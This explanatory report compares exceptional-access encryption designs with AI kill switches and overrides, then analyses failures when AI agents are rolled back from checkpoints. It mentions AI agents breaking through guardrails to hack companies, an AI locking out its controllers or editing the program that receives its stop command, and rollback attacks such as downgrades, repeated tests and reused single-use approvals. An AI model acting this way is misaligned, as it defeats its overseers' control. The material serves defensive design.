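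Signal, another messaging service, uses secure enclaves, protected areas inside ordinary processors. Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. In 2024 Signal's engineers and their academic colleagues described a design that divides a user's key among enclaves of different makes, run by different cloud companies, so that a flaw in one make does not expose the key. They had already released part of it to millions of users. The design applies the lesson of the table by making the holders less likely to fail together. Signal chose a simpler design for backups of whole conversations, which it began to offer in 2025. The user's device generates a 64-character recovery key that Signal never receives, and a user who loses the key loses the backup.

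No theft from Apple's or WhatsApp's vaults has become public. This is some evidence that they are secure, because they protect a great many people and must attract attackers, though a spy agency that had succeeded would keep quiet. Access requests are also easier to verify than in police escrow, because they come from the customer, who knows something the company doesn't, and nobody has to check a court order from an unfamiliar police force.

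### Unlocking a phone that the police have seized

Ray Ozzie, a former chief technical officer of Microsoft, tried to give the police access to locked phones without enabling mass surveillance. His proposal, CLEAR, does not cover messages in transit. As Green (2018), in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie’s “Clear” Proposal*, explains, it would work like this:

1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in the phone and keeps the private key in a vault.
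2. When the owner sets a passcode, the phone encrypts a code that can unlock it with the public key and stores the result.
3. Police who have seized the phone make it display the encrypted code, for example as a barcode, and send this to the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer checks the request, decrypts the code in the vault and sends it back.
5. The police enter the code. The phone opens, but it also blows fuses in one of its own chips, which stops it from changing its stored data or connecting to a network ever again.

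Someone who stole the manufacturer's private key would still need each phone in hand to use the key. The blown fuses preserve the evidence, and an owner who gets back a dead phone knows that someone has opened it.

In May 2017 Ozzie presented the idea to a group of security experts, who noticed no serious flaw. The cryptographer Eran Tromer found one while listening to Ozzie's talk at Columbia University in January 2018. *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol* (Tromer, 2018) describes how a criminal could unlock a victim's phone. The criminal makes the locked phone display its barcode, programs a second phone to show the same barcode, and leaves the second phone at a staged crime scene. The police find it, get a warrant and obtain the code from the manufacturer. When they type the code into the planted phone, it transmits the code to the criminal, who unlocks the victim's phone.

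The attack works even when every official follows the rules and the warrant is genuine, because the design relies on a suspect's phone to identify itself. Like the Clipper chip, it places a control in a device that an untrusted person can manipulate. Tromer thought that tamper-resistant hardware or measurements of the phone's response time might prevent the attack, but that they would add cost and new ways to fail. He also noted that a criminal would have to repeat the whole process for each victim, so the attack threatens a company director with valuable secrets more than the general public.

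Critics also doubted that manufacturers could protect the vault. Ozzie compared its keys to the ones that companies already use to sign software updates. Green answered that a company might use a signing key once a month, but would need an unlocking key dozens of times a day. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that a stolen signing key is also easier to detect, because the thief has to put falsely signed software on somebody's device, where others may find it, whereas decrypting data need not leave any public trace.

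Supporters of further research argue that the unlocking key need not leave the vault more often than a signing key does. According to Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, the cryptographer Mayank Varia suggested that manufacturers could handle unlocking requests on the same schedule as software updates. Monteiro thinks this weakens the objection about frequency, but investigators might have to wait weeks for a request to be handled.

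The self-destruction feature depends on a chip that nobody can bypass. Green doubted that anyone could build one, since Apple had spent five years on a chip with a similar purpose, limiting guesses at an iPhone's passcode. By 2018, Cellebrite and Grayshift were selling the police tools that bypassed Apple's chip. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, put Grayshift's price at $15,000 for 300 phones, or $50 each. These tools also weaken the case for CLEAR because they gave the police access without requiring every manufacturer to change its phones.

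Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) assessed the proposal in more depth in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework*. They could not answer most of the framework's questions because the proposal lacked detail, but they did identify some drawbacks. The police would probably have to compensate owners for the destroyed phones, at several hundred dollars each. A suspect could defeat the scheme by installing an app that encrypts files a second time. Some countries would insist on keeping unlocking centres on their own territory.

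The computer scientist Stefan Savage worked out a related design in more detail in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone keeps a copy of the passcode in a component that the rest of the phone can write to but not read. To get the passcode, police need the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular phone and must keep the phone for an extended period before the component responds. Afterwards, the phone displays a notice when it starts. The delay prevents access by a border guard or jealous partner who has the phone for ten minutes, but also by police who have a kidnapper's phone and need an address within the hour.

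To address worries about dishonest employees, Savage proposed requiring several people to approve each use and logging every use. He listed possible defences against Tromer's attack but did not build them into a complete protocol, and he presented the design as a starting point for research. Monteiro reports that researchers on both sides of the debate agree that no current proposal is ready for billions of phones. He also raises a problem that better engineering cannot fix, since such a system would put an access mechanism into the phones of people who are not suspected of anything.

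### Making each use expensive

In 2018, Charles Wright and Mayank Varia proposed "crypto crumple zones", named after the parts of a car that collapse in a crash to protect the passengers. With strong encryption, each key is one of so many possibilities that nobody can try them all. Wright and Varia would weaken the keys just enough to make a search possible, at a price the designers set. If one guess costs *c* and a key has 2*ᵇ* possible values, an average search costs about *c* × 2*ᵇ*⁻¹, so each additional bit doubles the price. They based part of the puzzle on the computation used in Bitcoin because they could estimate roughly what that work costs from the market.

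An eavesdropper would first have to solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle, which would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars and is meant to exclude everyone except governments. They would then have to solve a separate puzzle for each message, at a cost of $1,000 to $1 million each. If the gatekeeper puzzle cost $1 billion and each message $10,000, a government could read 1,000 messages for $10 million after paying the initial $1 billion. Reading a billion messages would cost $10 trillion, which rules out mass surveillance.

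This design has no spare key to steal or lose. But anyone rich enough can pay for access, including a hostile intelligence service, while the police of a poor country cannot afford it even with a valid warrant. Varia (2018), in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*, acknowledged that the system separates states from other attackers but not from one another, and suggested combining it with designs that do. *Seldom* (2024), a paper on an anonymity network, also criticizes crumple zones for providing no transparency.

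The protection also weakens as computers get cheaper. Varia told GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, that designers might change the gatekeeper puzzle every year or two, and that it should stay beyond the reach of other organisations for a few years. New puzzles do not protect messages someone has already recorded. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a message that costs $10,000 to open today would cost about $310 in ten years.

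Monteiro describes another proposal, "judge, jury and encryptioner", which requires the police to use time and public goodwill as well as money. To unlock a device, the police must first get approval from a group of custodians such as courts and universities. The system then picks other people's devices at random, and the police have to find these devices and persuade their owners to approve the request too. The police cannot easily do this in secret or thousands of times a day. The system's designers admit that it fails if a government can coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the selected owners.

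### Forcing each use into a public record

A high price may deter wrongful use, but it does not reveal it. *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) asks whether mathematics could make decryption impossible until the police have published a record of it. The proposed system uses a public ledger, a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly change.

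To read a suspect's future messages, the police ask a judge for a digital warrant that specifies which messages it covers. They then post an entry on the ledger containing the encrypted warrant, some public facts about it, and a proof that it obeys a fixed policy, such as a limit on the number of targets. Before sending a message, every user's software fetches the latest entry, then encrypts the message once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can open their copy only if the warrant covers that message. Otherwise, the copy reveals nothing about the message's contents. The ledger holds no decryption keys, so an attacker who takes it over does not obtain any.

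This works only for messages sent after the police have posted the entry, but investigators often want older ones. Opening those without a master key would require extractable witness encryption, which would encrypt a message so that proof of the ledger entry unlocks it. Cryptographers have candidates for a related technique in special cases, but a general version of the extractable kind probably cannot exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system of their type that opened old messages would yield a form of extractable witness encryption, and they concluded that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

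Even the version for future messages detects abuse but doesn't prevent all of it. A judge and a police officer who conspire can still read someone's messages, though they have to leave an entry on the ledger. Someone must then notice that the entry is wrong, which depends on how much the public may see. Criminals can also encrypt a message with their own software before sending it. Green and colleagues did not intend the system for deployment. Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* treats the system's properties as a minimum that any access system must meet before anyone debates building one.

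### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of the risks of lockout and misuse. A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise, which engineers call the "always/never" requirement. In 1960 members of a US congressional committee visited bases in Europe and saw American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to prevent their use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

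These locks, called permissive action links, block a weapon's arming circuits until someone enters a code. The troops who guard and carry the weapon do not have the code, which arrives with the order to use it. Engineers placed the lock deep inside the weapon, so removing it would take time and skill and might ruin the weapon. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, much as Apple's vault destroys a record after ten failed attempts. The armed forces also forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon.

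As far as is publicly known, nobody has ever used one of these weapons without authority. It is hard to judge how much the locks contributed to that, because governments keep most of the details secret and there is no public record of a determined attempt to defeat one.

Locking weapons with a code creates the risk that the code will not arrive when it is needed. An enemy who destroyed the headquarters that held the codes could leave every weapon locked. The US Navy resisted such controls for its missile submarines for decades, partly because messages may not reach a submarine in wartime. It did not introduce a system that required a code from outside the submarine until 1997. Britain has reportedly never put such locks on its submarine missiles.

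People who fear lockout may also defeat a lock that they officially accept. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American Minuteman missiles, wrote in 2004 that his commanders had set the unlock code to eight zeros so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Blair's account concerns a separate launch control for missiles in silos, not the locks on weapons in Europe, but whoever sets a code could be tempted to do the same.

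### Emergency accounts in ordinary IT

Companies and hospitals use "break-glass" access, named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm. The emergency administrator accounts that Microsoft recommends are one form. In hospitals, a doctor who normally sees only certain patients' records can open any record in an emergency, usually after entering a reason, and auditors review the use later. Hospitals accept some misuse because a lockout could kill a patient.

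Reviewing emergency overrides afterwards works only if they are rare. In 2006, the Norwegian researchers Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital's record system and found that staff used the override so often, and for so many patients, that it had become routine. With thousands of overrides to review, an auditor cannot pick out the one employee who opened a record out of curiosity. The remedy is to fix the ordinary permissions so that staff do not need the override for everyday work.

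Facebook experienced the opposite failure on 4 October 2021. A faulty command during maintenance disconnected its data centres from one another and from the internet, and the failure also disabled the internal tools that engineers would have used to repair it. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, a recovery method that did not depend on the broken network. This worked, but slowly, because the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook's head of infrastructure wrote afterwards that better security every day was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

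### What the lasting designs have in common

Threshold schemes, backup vaults, nuclear locks and emergency accounts have all survived years of use. In each, the people who recover access already own or command what they are unlocking. No recent proposal for police access to other people's encrypted data has had such use, so nobody knows how one would perform.

Most of the designs that have lasted have a narrow scope. A successful request to Apple's vault opens one customer's passwords, so a mistake harms one person. Emergency administrator accounts are the exception, so they need many other precautions. Making recovery slow or laborious, with a ten-guess limit or a trip to a safe, stops an attacker from repeating a success thousands of times. Requiring someone to be physically present forces a remote attacker to send an accomplice. Alerting the owner whenever recovery is used gives them a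 chance to object, if alerts are rare enough that someone reads them. Requiring more than one holder protects against a single thief or corrupt employee, but much less against a deception that reaches them all.

None of these designs has all of these features, and having several does not guarantee that a design is secure. Apple's vault needs no physical presence and can respond within minutes, because the passcode and the limit on guesses provide most of its protection. CLEAR had narrow scope, physical possession and visible use, but Tromer still found a way to make the police help a criminal. In an emergency, narrow scope and visible use seldom delay an authorised person, but a waiting period, a journey to a data centre or a search for a third key holder can each cause a lockout when time is short.

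## How far does an AI override resemble an encryption backdoor?

Opponents of new US AI rules compare a switch for stopping an AI system to an encryption backdoor, a deliberately built way around a system's protection. They often cite the Clipper chip.

### Who makes the comparison

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, after some US politicians and commentators had proposed hardware that could disable such chips remotely. The company argued that such a switch would create a single point of failure, a part whose compromise brings down everything that relies on it. NVIDIA's chips also work in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, so a hacker who took over the switch could disrupt those as well as chatbots. The company compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's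 parking brake. It did not object to optional software that lets people find or wipe their own phones, because the user controls it. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in assuring foreign buyers that the US government cannot switch off their chips.

A year later, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece on the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, extended the argument to AI models. Its author had already criticised the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips. The AI Kill Switch Act would let CISA order leading AI developers to build in ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The author concedes that Clipper threatened confidentiality, since outsiders might read private messages, whereas a kill switch threatens availability, since a service people rely on might stop. But the author argues that Congress would again be solving one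 security problem by creating another. If banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, a switch at the developer could stop them all.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece by a group of lawyers and technologists, also predicts new risks to infrastructure. It treats as science fiction the idea that an AI could change the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers. The CyberScoop author takes the danger more seriously because AI agents had recently broken through their guardrails and hacked other companies.

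The flaw in Clipper let users evade the police but did not let outsiders read anything. NVIDIA and CyberScoop both cite it as evidence that hostile parties will exploit a backdoor, but the wiretaps at Vodafone Greece are better evidence of that danger. The Clipper flaw instead supports the worry that an AI might disable its override while everything still appears to work.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), written by a Stanford law student, makes a narrower comparison, between encryption backdoors and proposals to detect dangerous AI projects through the cloud companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that these companies report when foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. But customers can keep their own encryption keys and run programs in protected hardware that the cloud company cannot look into. To judge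 what a customer's model could do, the company might have to build a way to decrypt the customer's data, which would be a form of exceptional access.

Lu argues that US courts would probably reject a broad requirement of this kind. Forcing a company to write decryption software could amount to compelled speech, and government-ordered searches of customers' encrypted files could violate the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The courts did not settle the speech question in 2016, when the FBI demanded that Apple help unlock a gunman's iPhone, because the FBI found another way in. Lu expects fewer legal problems with routine records, such as who rented the chips and how much computing they used, but these are weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous. The comparison with escrow is close here because the proposals involve reading private data, whereas an AI system can be stopped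 without reading any data.

### What the Chip Security Act would do

The US proposal closest to becoming law would track chips but not disable them. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the House's annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a reliable way to check whether anyone had illegally diverted an exported chip. The permitted methods include inspections at the buyer's site, regular attestations from a company that keeps secure control of the chips, and location checks by "ping". The requirements would not apply to chips in the United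 States, and the department could waive them under certain conditions after notifying Congress.

In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100*t* km away. A round trip of 0.8 milliseconds puts it within 80 km. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity. Real networks add further delays, so precise checks need servers close to the chips.

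The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* rejects the comparison with Clipper. The fund, which supports the bill, is the campaign arm of an organisation that works on risks from AI. It argues that a ping check is not a backdoor, because the chip's owner knows about the software and controls it, and not a kill switch, because the chip keeps working wherever it is. The software also cannot see what the chip is computing. Clipper needed special hardware and a secret algorithm to let the government read messages, whereas a ping check needs only a software update. Companies would receive the results and notify the government if they found credible evidence of smuggling.

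This is a good defence of ping checks, but the fund overstates the bill's guarantees when it says the bill forbids kill switches. Huizenga's text provides only that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. That is weaker than a ban, and the department could later require "enhanced" mechanisms after a further study. The department could also keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, so the data would not necessarily stay with companies. The CyberScoop article is even less faithful to the text, because it claims that the bill mandates a kill switch.

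NVIDIA's position has also shifted. In March 2026 its trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says the company's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers use to verify their chips' identity and location for government audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. These companies would still operate it themselves, but they could no longer refuse it. This blurs the distinction NVIDIA drew in 2025 between features that users choose and controls that others impose.

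*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the Senate's version of the defence bill was due to include the Chip Security Act. On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, had agreed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

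Some supporters of chip controls consider the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, notes that the original May 2025 version gave the department 180 days to impose the main requirement, not a year. Rehman would also prefer inspections at random times, because smugglers could move chips before a regular one. The March 2026 version that Rehman quotes required a rule on reporting chips that fail their checks, whereas Huizenga's text only permits such a rule.

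A location check only provides information, so it neither restricts nor releases anything. It would become part of a restricting override if a later rule made chips stop working after a failed check.

### Comparing the features

None of these authors compares escrow and AI overrides feature by feature. The comparison below is original analysis, as are the cost calculations and exceptions that follow it. The comparison separates a company's override of its own agent from a government-ordered shutdown at an AI developer, because they differ in who decides and how many people the decision affects.

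| Feature | Police key escrow | Company overriding its own agent | Government-ordered shutdown at a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Secrecy of messages | Control of the agent | Control of the developer's models |
| Main adversary | Thieves, spies and corrupt officials | The agent, or someone directing it | The model, and outsiders who want to stop it |
| Who decides | Police and courts, without the owner | The owner | A government agency, acting through the developer |
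| Is use covert? | Yes | No | No, since the service stops |
| Where it must work | Every product and police force | One company | A few developers and their data centres |
| Time allowed | Two hours under US rules in the 1990s | Seconds to stop, often days to release | Seconds to days, depending on the danger |

The owner of a stolen key for signing stop commands can cancel it, but cannot make a message secret again once a thief has read it. Signing keys also need no spare copies, so a company can have an override without the large store of spare keys that made escrow attractive to spies. Loss of control can still cause permanent harm, however. If a thief switches off the database agent's filter, the company can switch it back on but cannot recall customer records that the agent has already sent out.

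An AI override is harder to secure than key escrow in one respect, because the AI agent starts inside the system, while a thief who wants an escrow key usually has to break in. Locking the signing key in a vault does little good if the agent can edit the program that receives the stop command.

A company that stops its own agent is like an owner who keeps a spare key in a safe deposit box, which the critics of escrow considered reasonable. A government-ordered shutdown is a less clear case. The developer controls its own model, but the company with the database agent may be its customer and could lose the agent through a decision it had no part in. NVIDIA's comparison with the parking brake fits that customer's situation.

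Police would have used key escrow covertly, but people who depend on an AI agent will soon notice if an override shuts it down. An override that switches off the agent's filter is easier to hide, because the agent may appear to work normally until it does something the filter would have blocked. Operators may want to hide the details of a shutdown plan from the agent, but they can still disclose them to auditors.

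The cases also differ in scale, since the company's override needs only a few authorised staff, whereas universal escrow would have had to serve thousands of police forces. Ordering a few large developers to shut down their models would also involve few sites, but putting a kill switch in every exported chip would recreate much of escrow's scale problem. A shutdown at the developer would not stop copies of models it has published for anyone to run, just as escrow would not have reached criminals who used other encryption software.

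An AI override can have separate protections for stopping an agent, which is usually urgent, and for restoring its powers, which is usually dangerous. The need for speed therefore counts less against it than against police escrow, where the urgent action was also the dangerous one and critics thought two hours too short for careful checks. Stopping an agent may have to be much faster than that, since the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but it needs few checks if a mistaken stop does little harm. Restoring the agent's powers can usually wait until morning, which leaves time to fetch a key from a safe and telephone several directors.

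### A forged stop and a forged release

A forged restricting override usually reduces availability, while a forged releasing override reduces safety. The company can use this difference to decide how many people must approve each action. Suppose there are five possible approvers with the same failure rates as the five key holders in the earlier threshold example, including the 2% chance that one deception reaches them all.

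For the stop command, let a false stop cost $1,000 in lost maintenance and a failed stop cost $1 million in damaged data. For the release, let a false release cost $1 million and a failure to release cost $1,000 in delay. If each year brings one attempted forgery and one genuine need for each override, then

expected cost = P(misuse) × cost of false use + P(lockout) × cost of failed use.

| Approvals needed, out of five | Yearly cost of the stop command | Yearly cost of the release |
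|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $242,000 |
| 2 | $500 | $42,100 |
| 3 | $8,600 | $21,100 |
| 4 | $81,500 | $20,100 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $20,400 |

In this invented example, the cheapest stop command needs one person's approval and the cheapest release needs four, because the best threshold depends on which mistake costs more. About $20,000 of the release's yearly cost comes from the shared risk, so checking requests through separate channels would again help more than raising the threshold.

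The warnings about key escrow apply most strongly to releasing overrides, which lift an AI's safeguards. Like an escrow key, a releasing override gives power to whoever holds it, and its use can go unnoticed. If a software supplier builds one such override for all its customers, a single theft endangers all of them.

Galligan's *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* compares a releasing override to an encryption backdoor. It discusses a dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that such uses were already illegal and that contractors should not dictate operations. Galligan argues that a special version of Claude without these limits would be like a backdoor, because others could steal it, copy it or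 demand the same. Galligan accepts that the military has good reason to worry that a model might refuse orders when it is most needed, but considers weakened safeguards more dangerous.

Galligan acknowledges that a person either has an encryption key or does not, whereas users can sometimes get around a model's limits without any official exception. Galligan thinks this makes exceptions more dangerous, because they would further weaken limits that are already soft. But it could also mean that an exception adds less risk, since determined attackers may have other ways in. An exception most resembles a backdoor when it takes the form of a modified model or a hidden setting that someone could steal. Changing a contract's wording creates nothing to steal, although Galligan expects that it would lead to pressure for a modified model or hidden setting.

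### When stopping is dangerous

A stop command can restrict or release an AI, depending on what it stops. Suppose the company adds a second AI to review the database agent's commands. A forged order to stop the reviewer would release the agent to act unchecked. The company can prevent this by making the agent pause whenever the reviewer fails to respond. The forged order would then only make the agent unavailable.

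That precaution does not work when the two systems belong to rivals. If an attacker stops the AI that defends a bank's network, the attacker's own AI keeps running. A government that shuts down one developer's models may also give an advantage to a competitor outside its reach. Even an unused stop command can give its holder leverage. The CyberScoop article warns that the AI Kill Switch Act would reinforce European fears that the US government could shut down American technology at will. Europe is already developing alternatives.

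A rollback can also remove a safeguard. Suppose engineers discover on Tuesday that the database agent can use passwords it finds in unrelated files, and they fix the fault. If someone restores Monday's version, the fault returns. An attacker might request the rollback to bring the fault back, which security engineers call a downgrade attack. Staff might approve it because restoring an earlier version looks like a cautious repair.

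Finally, stopping a system may endanger people who depend on it. If a false stop in the cost example costs $1 million, as much as a failed one, the cheapest arrangement requires three approvals instead of one, and its expected cost rises from about $250 to about $30,000 a year. Three people also cannot confer in a few seconds, so requiring more approvals is a poor solution when the danger is immediate.

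It may be better to limit what the stop command does. If an AI adjusts the drug pumps in a hospital, an emergency stop could block it from changing doses, keep the pumps running at the last rate a doctor approved, and call a nurse. A mistaken stop would then do less harm, so one person could use the command quickly. Switching off the pumps would remain a separate action that needs more approvals.

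## Can an agent's actions be rolled back safely?

Stopping an agent leaves its mistakes in place, so staff often want to roll back its actions too. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey. But rollback restores only what a checkpoint recorded, so an agent can resume with a mixture of old and current information and do new damage.

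### What a checkpoint records

Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. The systems differ mainly in how much they record.

The narrowest checkpoints cover only the agent framework, the program that runs the agent and tracks its work. They contain the conversation, intermediate results and the remaining steps. The LangGraph framework saves a checkpoint after each round of steps, and CrewAI does so by default after each completed task. Neither framework's checkpoints include the files that the agent has changed.

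Coding agents usually save copies of the files they work on. Cline and Hermes both keep a hidden version history of the project, separate from the one the programmers use. Hermes saves a checkpoint just before changing a file, and Cline saves one just afterwards. These checkpoints leave out running programs and most things outside the project folder. Hermes also skips files larger than 10 MB and by default keeps only 20 checkpoints per project, so it may be unable to restore a large file or an old version.

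The broadest checkpoints copy a whole machine. E2B, a cloud service that runs each agent in an isolated virtual computer, briefly pauses that computer and copies its disk and memory, including any running programs. This takes more time and storage than copying a few files.

Restoring even a full copy of the database agent's machine does not undo a refund to a customer, an email to a supplier or changes to other people's systems. The customer database probably runs on another server with its own nightly backup, so staff who restore both the agent and the database may bring them back to different points in time.

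### Old and current parts together

Suppose staff saved a checkpoint at time *c* and restore it at a later time *r*. The agent then resumes from three parts:

(saved parts as they were at *c*, unsaved parts in whatever state they are in, outside world as it is at *r*).

In an uninterrupted run, all three would come from the same moment, but after a rollback they may form a combination that could never have occurred otherwise. Wu and colleagues say a safe recovery must preserve "execution continuity", meaning that everything the agent relies on still fits together as one possible history. A rollback can break this even if the software works as designed and nobody has tampered with the checkpoint.

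An agent might remove malicious code from a project, scan the cleaned files and note that they passed. If someone then restores the earlier files, the agent keeps its note, which was true only of the cleaned files, and may release the malicious version as safe. Wu and colleagues produced this result in Hermes, whose rollback restores the files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation.

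This is a case of incomplete coverage, in which the checkpoint omits something that a later decision depends on. It can also happen after a crash. If a framework saves the note "settings file checked" but not the file itself, and the machine then rebuilds the file from an old template, the agent will use settings that nobody has checked. Saving the evidence with the decision, or repeating the check after every restore, prevents this.

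A checkpoint can also include all the necessary parts but mix parts from different moments. Cline lets users restore the files, the task history or both. This is convenient, but restoring only the files can leave new test results in the history alongside old code. Capturing the files and history at the same instant and restoring them together prevents this.

The outside world may have changed since the checkpoint. A restored list of people who may receive confidential documents might include an employee who has since left. In another of the study's demonstrations, Cline was moving settings between a test mailbox and a real one, and the mail service kept track of which was selected. After a rollback, Cline repeated a forwarding rule meant for the test mailbox, but the service applied it to the real one. An agent can avoid such errors by naming the mailbox in every request and rechecking outside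 facts before it acts. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 vague references in the agents' saved states, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. They recommend recording exact dates, names and versions instead.

Replaying a step may also give a different result, because language models and many tests involve chance. Suppose a release test checks a random sample of features and catches a certain defect 80% of the time. A release with that defect has a 20% chance of passing a single test, but if someone can roll back and repeat the test, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Saving each result before anything else can fail, and limiting the number of retries, would prevent this.

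Finally, rollback can leave the agent with no record of something it did outside the restored system. An agent might create a new password for a cloud service, crash before recording it, and create another after the restore. The first password still works, but nobody is tracking it.

### How often rollback goes wrong

Wu and colleagues measured these failures on 347 tasks from two benchmarks. The tasks included command-line work, database queries and chores in a simulated household. They ran each task on five systems, all using the language model DeepSeek-v4, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback function and checked for the five failures. The table shows the percentage of runs with each failure, calculated from their counts.

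| System | Main thing it saves | Incomplete coverage | Parts from different moments | Outside world changed | Different result on replay | Unrecorded outside action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | Framework | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Files | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Files | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
| E2B | Whole machine | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
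| All runs | | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2% |

Saving the whole machine eliminated the two failures that arise inside it, but not the others. Saving the files and part of the conversation slightly reduced incomplete coverage but introduced a new problem, because the files and the conversation could get out of sync.

Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could make the task fail or change its result. This definition is broad, so the high figures do not mean that an attacker could exploit two-thirds of rollbacks. The systems also save checkpoints at different times, so the table is not a ranking of their security. However, the researchers chose 30 of the failures and tried to turn each into an attack by giving the agent a malicious instruction file, and all 30 attacks worked.

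The low figure for unrecorded outside actions probably understates the risk for businesses. Few of the benchmark tasks involved paying anyone or sending a message, so a rollback could rarely erase the record of such an action. An agent that handles refunds all day would take these actions much more often.

### Paying twice on one approval

Suppose a manager approves a $500 payment to a supplier. The framework saves a checkpoint that records the payment as approved but not yet made. The agent pays, but the next step fails before the framework can save another checkpoint. The framework restores the earlier checkpoint, which still records the payment as not made, so the agent pays the supplier again.

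Banks and payment companies use reference numbers to stop ordinary software from making duplicate payments. If a program repeats a request with the same number, the bank recognises the duplicate and does not pay again. But Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACRFence* that an AI agent restored to an earlier state writes its request afresh and may invent a new number. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output does not reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the processors can still change the text. When the researchers tested a coding agent with a simulated bank, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, while ten runs without a restore led to none. Ten trials are few, but the comparison shows that the restore caused the duplicates.

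A crash at the wrong moment may be an accident, but a supplier who would gain from a second payment might also cause one. In *Safe to Resume?*, the equivalent demonstration on LangGraph used a receipt service that an attacker controlled. The attacker did not control the payment service, which worked correctly.

Rollback can also restore an approval that the agent has already used. Many systems represent an approval as a signed token that is valid for one use. If the agent uses the token and someone then restores an earlier checkpoint, the agent has the token again and no record of having used it. A server that checks only the signature will accept the token again, because the signature is still genuine. An employee could exploit this to delete one customer's data with an approval that a manager gave for deleting another's. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, both attempts to reuse a token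 succeeded against a server that checked only the signature. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

The list works because it is stored on the server, so rolling back the agent does not roll back the list. It would fail if someone rolled back the server too. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after an administrator restored the server from a snapshot.

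Changing when an agent saves its progress is not enough to make recovery safe, because a crash can still occur between the action and the save. Wu and colleagues caused such failures in 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to computing resources. When the agent acted first and saved afterwards, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it saved first and acted afterwards, recovery went wrong in 93, because the saved record included an action that had never happened.

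A better solution is to fix the reference number when the manager approves the payment. An ordinary program, not the language model, would attach "invoice 4071, approval 1" to every attempt. If a restored agent tries to pay again, the bank finds that reference and returns the original receipt. The company should also keep its own list of references, because payment services do not keep them forever. Stripe, for example, may delete them after 24 hours, so its records might not protect a company that restores last week's checkpoint.

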